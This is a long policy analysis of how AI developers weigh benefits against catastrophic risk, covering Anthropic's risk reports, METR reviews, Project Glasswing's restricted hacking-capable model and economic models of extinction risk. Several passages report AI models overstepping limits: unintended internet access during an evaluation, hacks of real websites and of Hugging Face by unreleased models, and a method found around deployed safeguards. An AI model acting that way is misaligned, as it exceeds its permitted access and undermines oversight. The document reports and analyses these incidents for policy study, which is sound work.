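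Anthropic also downgraded one of its February verdicts after finding a gap in its safeguards. For eleven months, it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people took part. A risk rating that assumes working safeguards can therefore be wrong for months before anyone notices, and Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is what similar mistakes remain undiscovered.

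Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's list of benefits had grown to include giving a model with strong hacking skills to defenders first, refusing to support certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, backing state safety laws, and sharing information about risks. Anthropic again concluded that its development passed a cost-benefit test. In February it had warned that it might have to rely more on the benefit argument if risks rose. By August it had raised some of its risk ratings, but it still had no measure of how much risk the benefits could justify.

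The comparison also leaves out a major risk, cyberattacks. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic doesn't include them among its core threats. The reason may be that its policy covers only the most extreme harms, and most cyberattacks are far less severe. But Anthropic counts protection against cyberattacks as a benefit, so a fair comparison would also count the danger of helping attackers.

Anthropic did estimate the probability of one threat, the development of new biological or chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given group would try, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. For ten groups, the total is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which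 matches the range Mowshowitz quotes. He considers the 5% to 20% estimate far too low, especially for accidents.

These figures allow a rough calculation. Anthropic noted that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which puts the cost of one such event at $10 trillion or more. It thought a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage, or $100 trillion. The expected damage is then between $0.5 billion and $200 billion a year. If Anthropic's models accounted for a tenth of that, benefits of $1 billion a year would be 20 times the expected harm at the low end and only a twentieth of it at the high end, and a risk rating of "low" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

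### What outsiders checked

METR, the non-profit that ran the trials of AI-assisted programming, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The conclusion could still have been right, but the published argument gave outsiders too little reason to believe it.

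A second METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the August section on misalignment. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR expects different terms in future. The August report also contains a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, which is not an independent judge of its own safety.

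No outside organisation appears to have formally reviewed the benefit argument in either report. METR's two reviews each cover one kind of risk. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers consider whether the company has given enough information about the risks, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how it could reduce the risks further. They could criticise the benefit argument as part of the reasoning, but nobody is required to ask them to. The policy also selects reviewers for their experience in testing AI for dangerous abilities, which doesn't qualify them to judge how much a model improves healthcare.

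The best evidence on benefits comes from Anthropic's own *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company writes that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. These examples are more concrete than the February list, and an outsider could check them. But finding a flaw prevents an attack only if someone fixes it before an attacker uses it, and a faster report saves lives only if it changes what health workers do. The Long-Term Benefit Trust wrote a closing commentary, but the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance, not an outside reviewer.

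### What other companies and the law count

Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk threshold, however useful the model was, unless it could reduce the risk. Below that threshold, it would weigh benefits along with risks. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the threshold takes some account of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. A model that matches a dangerous one already on the market might not count as critical.

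Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assessed whether the safeguards on its most capable models had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. An internal group advised the company's leaders, who made the decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI could therefore relax its safeguards because of a competitor without showing that its own model had any benefits.

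Google DeepMind's framework from the same year required an internal governance body to accept the safety argument for a model that had reached a critical level of capability before the company made it generally available. Google DeepMind too warned that it might adopt some measures only if other developers did the same.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, usually in terms of capability levels. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge each risk, and all the risks combined, to be acceptable with a safety margin. Benefits don't appear in the code's acceptance criteria. But each company writes its own criteria, so a company could try to argue for a looser limit on a more useful model.

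California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow what they publish. It sets no acceptable level of risk and has no rule on whether benefits can offset risk, so a developer can use Anthropic's test, Meta's ceiling or some other method. New York's legislature initially passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often judge whether a risk is unreasonable partly by the usefulness of the activity, so they might have considered a model's benefits when applying the ban. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published safety plans and incident reports instead.

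### Should companies make this judgement?

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They see how people use them, which safeguards fail and what stronger systems are on the way. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for disclosing embarrassing mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to discover. A company can also reconsider a decision within weeks.

This advantage has limits. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A developer also can't infer from how a model works how much a hospital benefits from it, or how much risk people in other countries are willing to bear.

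The argument from competition is stronger. A careful company that stops alone loses its influence, and a careless one may take its customers. But every developer can make this argument, and each may sincerely believe that it's the careful one. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 4% if two companies both continue and 1% if both stop. Each believes that the risk would rise to 5% if it stopped alone, because its rival would have less reason to be careful. Marginal risk analysis therefore gives each company a good reason to continue, and the risk stays at 4%, although both would prefer 1%.

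The companies' financial interests make their judgements harder to trust. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. It had told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, as Associated Press reported in *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). If Anthropic concluded in a Risk Report that the benefits no longer justified the risks, it would have to give up the work that much of its valuation depends on. Mowshowitz can see both sides of the benefit argument but thinks Anthropic obviously can't be objective about it.

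Harsher criticism came the day before the share sale, when more than a thousand people, including Nobel laureates, backed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls this attempt reckless. Anthropic argues in its policy that others would build such systems anyway, with weaker protections. That argument depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped and on how much its progress pushes them to keep going, but the company's reports don't estimate either.

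Even honest companies couldn't use these methods to divide a risk budget among themselves, because their risk ratings aren't on a common scale and each company chooses which benefits to count. If one cites lives saved and another cites its advice to lawmakers, nobody can tell which should get the larger allowance. It would help if all companies used a common reporting form that had the same categories of harm, a range of probabilities for each, and benefits broken down by use.

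Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and the government could block risky training. Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

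Binding rules would address the competition problem in the two-company example, at least within one country, because neither company would have to stop alone. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. That worry is reasonable when a leading developer helps write the rules, since small rivals may find outside testing harder to afford.

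The government would still have to decide whether to count benefits. If it did, most of the evidence for those benefits would come from the developers asking for permission.

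## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: a dangerous model given first to defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Through a programme of the same name, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The programme comes close to giving a risk allowance to the use with the highest benefit-to-risk ratio, although Anthropic published no estimate of that ratio.

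Outside tests confirmed that the model was unusually capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Mythos Preview completed one of the simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

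### Why defenders came first

Security teams look for mistakes in software to repair them, and criminals look for the same mistakes to exploit them, so a model that is good at finding mistakes helps both. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which suggests that a developer couldn't easily remove the hacking ability without making the model worse at coding and reasoning.

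Giving the model to defenders first can still bring far more benefit per unit of risk than general release. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this kind of programme "differential access". Only the people who maintain a program can repair it for all its users, and a few organisations maintain software that billions of people rely on. Suppose, hypothetically, that giving the model to 50 such organisations produces 60% of the possible defensive benefit and adds 1 unit of risk, because an employee might misuse it. General release then produces the other 40% but adds 99 units, because criminals get the model too. The first step yields 60 percentage points of benefit per unit of risk, and the second about 0.4.

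Defenders also need more time because they have to find and repair as many flaws as they can, while an attacker may need only one that works.

Anthropic had outlined a way to choose such users 18 months earlier, in October 2024, when it planned to relax safeguards for some partners after checking how trustworthy they were overall and how beneficial their use would be. Trustworthiness mainly affects the risk, so the two criteria roughly match the two halves of a benefit-to-risk ratio. The plan wasn't binding, and it didn't explain how to choose between a very useful partner and a very trustworthy one.

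### Who got access

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and several security companies. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

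On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many worked in sectors that the original group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

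That figure measures how much damage an attack could do, but the benefit of access also depends on how much the model reduces the chance of an attack. A large bank and a neglected water network might each serve 100 million people. If the bank already employs hundreds of security specialists, the model will probably do more good at the water network.

### A public version with filters

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but with more safeguards. Separate AI systems look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and didn't find one, although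 the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

The filters also blocked some very beneficial uses. Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, while outside biologists using Fable 5 had most of their biology questions answered by the older model. Anthropic therefore planned to give a small number of researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters. This allowance would cover one ability and one group of users rather than a whole model. By September, newer models intervened 85% less often on medical and biology questions, according to Anthropic figures reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

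Three days after the release, the US government overrode Anthropic's choice of users by ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government seemed worried about a way around the safeguards. Anthropic had seen that method used to find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

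Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, first to a group of American organisations, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 resumed about two weeks after the order. The government's rule divided users by nationality, which is a poor guide to benefit or risk because software made in one country is used around the world.

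### Verifying users instead of choosing partners

OpenAI opened its cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to many more defenders. In April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams after verifying them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI still forbids these users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission. It later promised to include national, state and local governments, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports.

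According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI doesn't think it is practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI mainly checks whether a user is trustworthy, whereas Anthropic also considered how many people depended on each partner. Under OpenAI's approach, a small town's water company can qualify without showing that millions of people rely on it.

But the risk grows with the number of users. If each user had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model, the chance of at least one case in a given year would be about 2% with 200 users and 39% with 5,000. OpenAI also had less reason to be selective with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5's hacking skill was two to three months ahead of the trend, compared with about seven months for Mythos Preview.

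The two companies' policies later became more similar. Axios reported that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. In October Anthropic let security teams apply for one of three levels of access, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and moved existing Glasswing partners into one of them.

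### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had used Claude Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where repairs went much more slowly.

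| Open-source flaws rated serious, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, which was 2% of the roughly 3,900 that Anthropic expected to prove real and serious. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that some repairs go unannounced. But it acknowledged that the model was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

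The results were similar after almost five months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's 26,153 open-source findings of all severities with its public list. The list showed 202 as fixed and Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, so between 0.8% and 1.6% had been fixed. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the comparison against the public list.

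In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but secrecy is a weaker excuse for totals that don't match.

A weaker model sometimes led to more repairs. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They were mostly repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to do it. Open-source software mainly lacked people to check and repair flaws, yet Anthropic initially offered 25 times as much in credits as it donated to open-source groups. Partners could also use the credits to write repairs. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits,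 with patching as one of its main aims.

In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### What nobody can attribute to Glasswing

Epoch AI examined public records from 21 major organisations and found that the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Mythos Preview may have caused much of this rise, but the organisations were also spending far more on searching for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Of Mythos Preview's five findings, one was a real security flaw, and it was minor.

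Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain. Its skill at exploitation saves defenders time by helping them tell real flaws from false alarms. But attackers probably gain more from it, since they need a flaw they can use. This strengthens the case for withholding the model from the public and weakens the claim that defenders gained much from having it. As with the virus experiments, only the benefit beyond the safer alternative counts, which here was an older model.

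Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that attacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre added that the methods weren't new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

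Neither this rise nor the absence of a catastrophe shows whether Glasswing worked, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. Preventing about 1/4,800 of that would cover the $104 million Anthropic initially committed, but nobody could detect such a small change in a figure this uncertain. Anthropic could have learned more by randomising the order in which similar projects got access.

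### A private company chose whom to protect

Organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Security companies that got access could build products their competitors couldn't match. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Outsiders still can't compare the full list with the organisations Anthropic turned down.

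A good reason to start with large technology companies is that when Microsoft or Apple repairs its software, hospitals and small businesses benefit without using the model. This argument is weaker for software that an organisation wrote for itself, because nobody else will repair it. It's also weaker for JPMorganChase than for the Linux Foundation, since a bank's repairs mainly protect its own customers.

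Anthropic later found a way to help more defenders without giving them the model. Since August, business customers have been able to get a list of flaws and suggested repairs by having Mythos 5 scan their code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this is much less risky than direct access because customers can't instruct the model to prepare an attack. However, the scans are available only to customers who can pay, and Anthropic still decides what to offer.

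Starting with large companies has benefits, but they don't explain why Anthropic should be the one to choose who gets access. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body including companies and public agencies might eventually run such work. That body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and exclude people with a financial interest in the outcome. But creating it would have taken time, and in April Anthropic already had the model and expected others to build similar ones soon.

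### A head start of a few months

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. Some of those companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by 6 to 7 months. On that estimate, an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026, although the gap could differ for a model so far ahead of the trend.

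A developer can't control who uses an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer also can't recall the model or see what people do with it, and that users can remove its safeguards with further training. It adds that defenders can run such models on their own computers without depending on a few companies, and that the largest models need expensive hardware, which limits their misuse to well-resourced attackers. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models. Closed developers have the opposite interest, since tighter scrutiny of open models would help them (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

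A short head start is valuable only if defenders use it to repair software. Suppose attackers will get a similar model in seven months and defenders have 3,900 serious flaws to repair. At 100 repairs a month, they would fix 700, or 18%, in that time. To fix them all, they would have to repair about 560 a month. Doubling the number of people making repairs would help as much as doubling the head start, and a company or government can pay for more people even if it can't delay a foreign competitor.

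The case for restricting a model also weakens as other models catch up. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, keeping Mythos from ordinary users prevents little extra harm but still denies them its benefits. A regulator should therefore review such restrictions every few months. This argument is a form of marginal risk analysis, though, and has the same weakness when every developer relies on it.

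### When the developer keeps the best model for itself

Anthropic also has models that it doesn't give to any outside defenders. In August it disclosed an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than Mythos 5, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. It had no plans to release the model. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 isn't evidence that it was keeping its best work for itself.

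By November, danger was more often the reason for holding models back. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. Some thought the problems were fixable, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. The companies' critics and leaders both have reasons to call these models extraordinary, but the sources described failures to control them, which would not help the companies promote their models.

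Restricting a model to internal use gives the whole risk allowance to its developer, which can use the model to build stronger ones and move further ahead of its rivals. This prevents most misuse by outsiders, but the model could still escape control. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

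Whether a company should keep a model internal depends on how much benefit and risk a release would add. Suppose the company's own use of a model brings society 10 units of benefit and adds 2 units of risk, a ratio of 5. Releasing the model would add 50 units of benefit and another 4 units of risk, a ratio of 12.5. If the internal use is worth its risk, the release is too, and a company that allowed only the internal use would be favouring itself. If the release added 40 units of risk instead of 4, its ratio would be 1.25, and the company could be right to keep the model internal. It would still have to show that its own use was worth the 2 units of risk.

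People can benefit from a model they never use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and anyone can now use the result. Some people told Mills that companies could keep their strongest models internal and offer the models' abilities through products for science or business, as Anthropic already does with Mythos 5's security scans. The developer would then decide which problems the model works on. A hospital or a poor country's government could ask for help but couldn't check what else the model was doing.

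## Who gains and who bears the risk: economic growth against extinction

People would share the risk of an AI catastrophe far more equally than they share the benefits of AI. If AI killed everyone, the dead would include people who had never used it. Economic models often omit this difference by treating humanity as one average person who receives all the benefits and bears all the risk.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) built two models to study how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In both, AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

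### Growth in exchange for a risk of extinction

In the first model, society chooses how long to run the AI, and each year brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. It should stop when another year's growth is worth less than the lives it endangers. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The stopping point is

v = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, so v has to reach 10. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000. Since that person consumes about $40,000 a year, v starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying.

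How quickly v rises depends on utility, economists' measure of how good a life is for the person living it. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is about 67%, so society would accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2%, g/δ would be 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society should never start. Jones says both risk figures are made up, so the 33% mainly shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumed risk.

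In the second model, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI. Suppose that extra consumption loses value faster than in the logarithmic case, so that utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 for an average American today. That person's utility is 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year, which covers both ordinary deaths and a preference for earlier benefits. The value of the whole future is then

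7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + growth rate).

This comes to 325 with the normal growth rate of 2% and 341.7 with 10% growth. Adopting the AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, which requires the risk δ to be below 4.9%.

Jones repeats the calculation under other assumptions. The parameter γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. It is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 in the example above.

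| Largest acceptable risk | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make the biggest difference when γ is 2 or 3. Cutting ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. For the average person, avoiding a death from cancer offsets a death from AI.

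As with the virus experiments, though, lower mortality should count in favour of the dangerous AI only to the extent that safer research couldn't achieve it. Jones also notes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk.

### What to spend on lowering the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

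How much of the $100,000 is worth spending depends on how much risk the money removes. In the main version, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it, lowering it from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the interests of people alive today.

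Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100% and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, among other things. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. For example, with an initial risk of 0.1% and the other main assumptions unchanged, the best policy is to spend nothing.

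The high average depends on guesses about how much extinction risk a given sum would remove, which nobody knows. In an August 2025 talk, Jones made the more modest claim that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American GDP, is straightforward to justify.

### What an average person hides

Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and so should be willing to accept more risk. In the second model with γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a risk of up to 10%, while someone who consumes twice as much as the average American should accept only 2.4%.

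These figures assume that AI speeds up everyone's growth equally. If AI left a person's income and health unchanged, that person should accept no risk. The poor would therefore have the strongest reason to accept the risk, but only if the growth reached them.

The model also fails for the poorest people. The value 7 − 1/c is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which would mean that death is better than life for them. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites World Bank figures showing that about one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. Jones chose the numbers to fit an average American, so they can't justify a decision made on behalf of the whole world.

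### One use and four verdicts

Suppose a country of 10 million people can approve one of two AI models. Each would add a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing everyone there. At $10 million per life, the risk costs each person $100 a year, or $1 billion in total. An investment model would bring $4 billion a year in benefits, nearly all to a tenth of the population. A medical model would bring $2 billion a year, shared equally.

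| Yearly amount per person | Investment model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each of 1 million people | $3,820 | $200 |
| Benefit to each of the other 9 million | $20 | $200 |
| Net gain for the 1 million, after the cost of the risk | $3,720 | $100 |
| Net gain for the 9 million, after the cost of the risk | −$80 | $100 |

A regulator who looks only at totals would choose the investment model, because its benefit is four times its expected harm, compared with twice for the medical model.

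A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. The investment model passes because its winners could pay the other nine million people $80 each. That would cost each winner $720 and still leave them $3,000 better off.

If the regulator requires actual compensation, it approves the investment model only after the winners have paid the losers. If it requires that each person expect to gain, it approves the medical model but rejects the investment model without such payments.

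The winners could also pay $180 to each of the other nine million people, which would leave those people as well off as under the medical model. Each winner would still gain $2,100, compared with $100 under the medical model. The regulator could make this payment a condition of the model's risk allowance and so get the larger total gain without leaving anyone worse off.

Measuring the risk in money also gives less weight to risks borne by poor people. The standard approach, described in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, adds up what everyone affected would pay for greater safety, and poor people can pay less. If the nine million would pay only $10 each to avoid the risk, their $20 benefit counts as a net gain, and the investment model passes all four tests without any compensation, even though they face the same chance of death as before.

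### Longer lives for people now alive

One of the largest benefits claimed for AI is a cure for ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and without better medicine everyone now alive will eventually die.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it then increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

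Less extreme assumptions lower the limit sharply. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, the limit for the 1,400-year case would be about 44%.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system itself. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

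The best launch date differs from person to person. If AI would add 20 years to any life, someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 71%, and someone with 60 years left only 25%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off also favours launching sooner. This argument holds only if the treatments reach them. Bostrom mentions that the leading country's citizens and the people who launch the AI might gain more than others, but does not analyse this. If only a tenth of the world could get the treatment, everyone else would bear the risk without benefiting.

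Averages also don't show how many people die. Suppose a procedure was certain to kill 97% of humanity, chosen at random, and gave the survivors 1,400 years each. Few people would agree to it, even though average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, making the procedure worthwhile under the simplest version of Bostrom's calculation.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, expects most people to refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that choosing the best date would require considering other important factors. His calculation shows that delay leads to more deaths, but not that people would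 accept the gamble or that anyone may take it for them.

### Imposing a risk on other people

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to try to work out what risks society accepts. He suggested that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than imposed ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit.

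Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reran Starr's analysis on the same data. They found that voluntary risk rose with roughly the 1.8th power of the benefit and imposed risk with the sixth, though only three data points supported the sixth-power figure. The two curves also crossed, so the ratio between them was not fixed at 1,000. The inputs were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 with another approach. They agreed with Starr that people seem to care whether they can control or avoid a risk. But accident statistics show only how much risk people have put up with, which may be more than they would have agreed to.

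In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. This view, called contractualism, compares individual complaints instead of adding them up, so a small convenience for millions of people can't outweigh one person's death.

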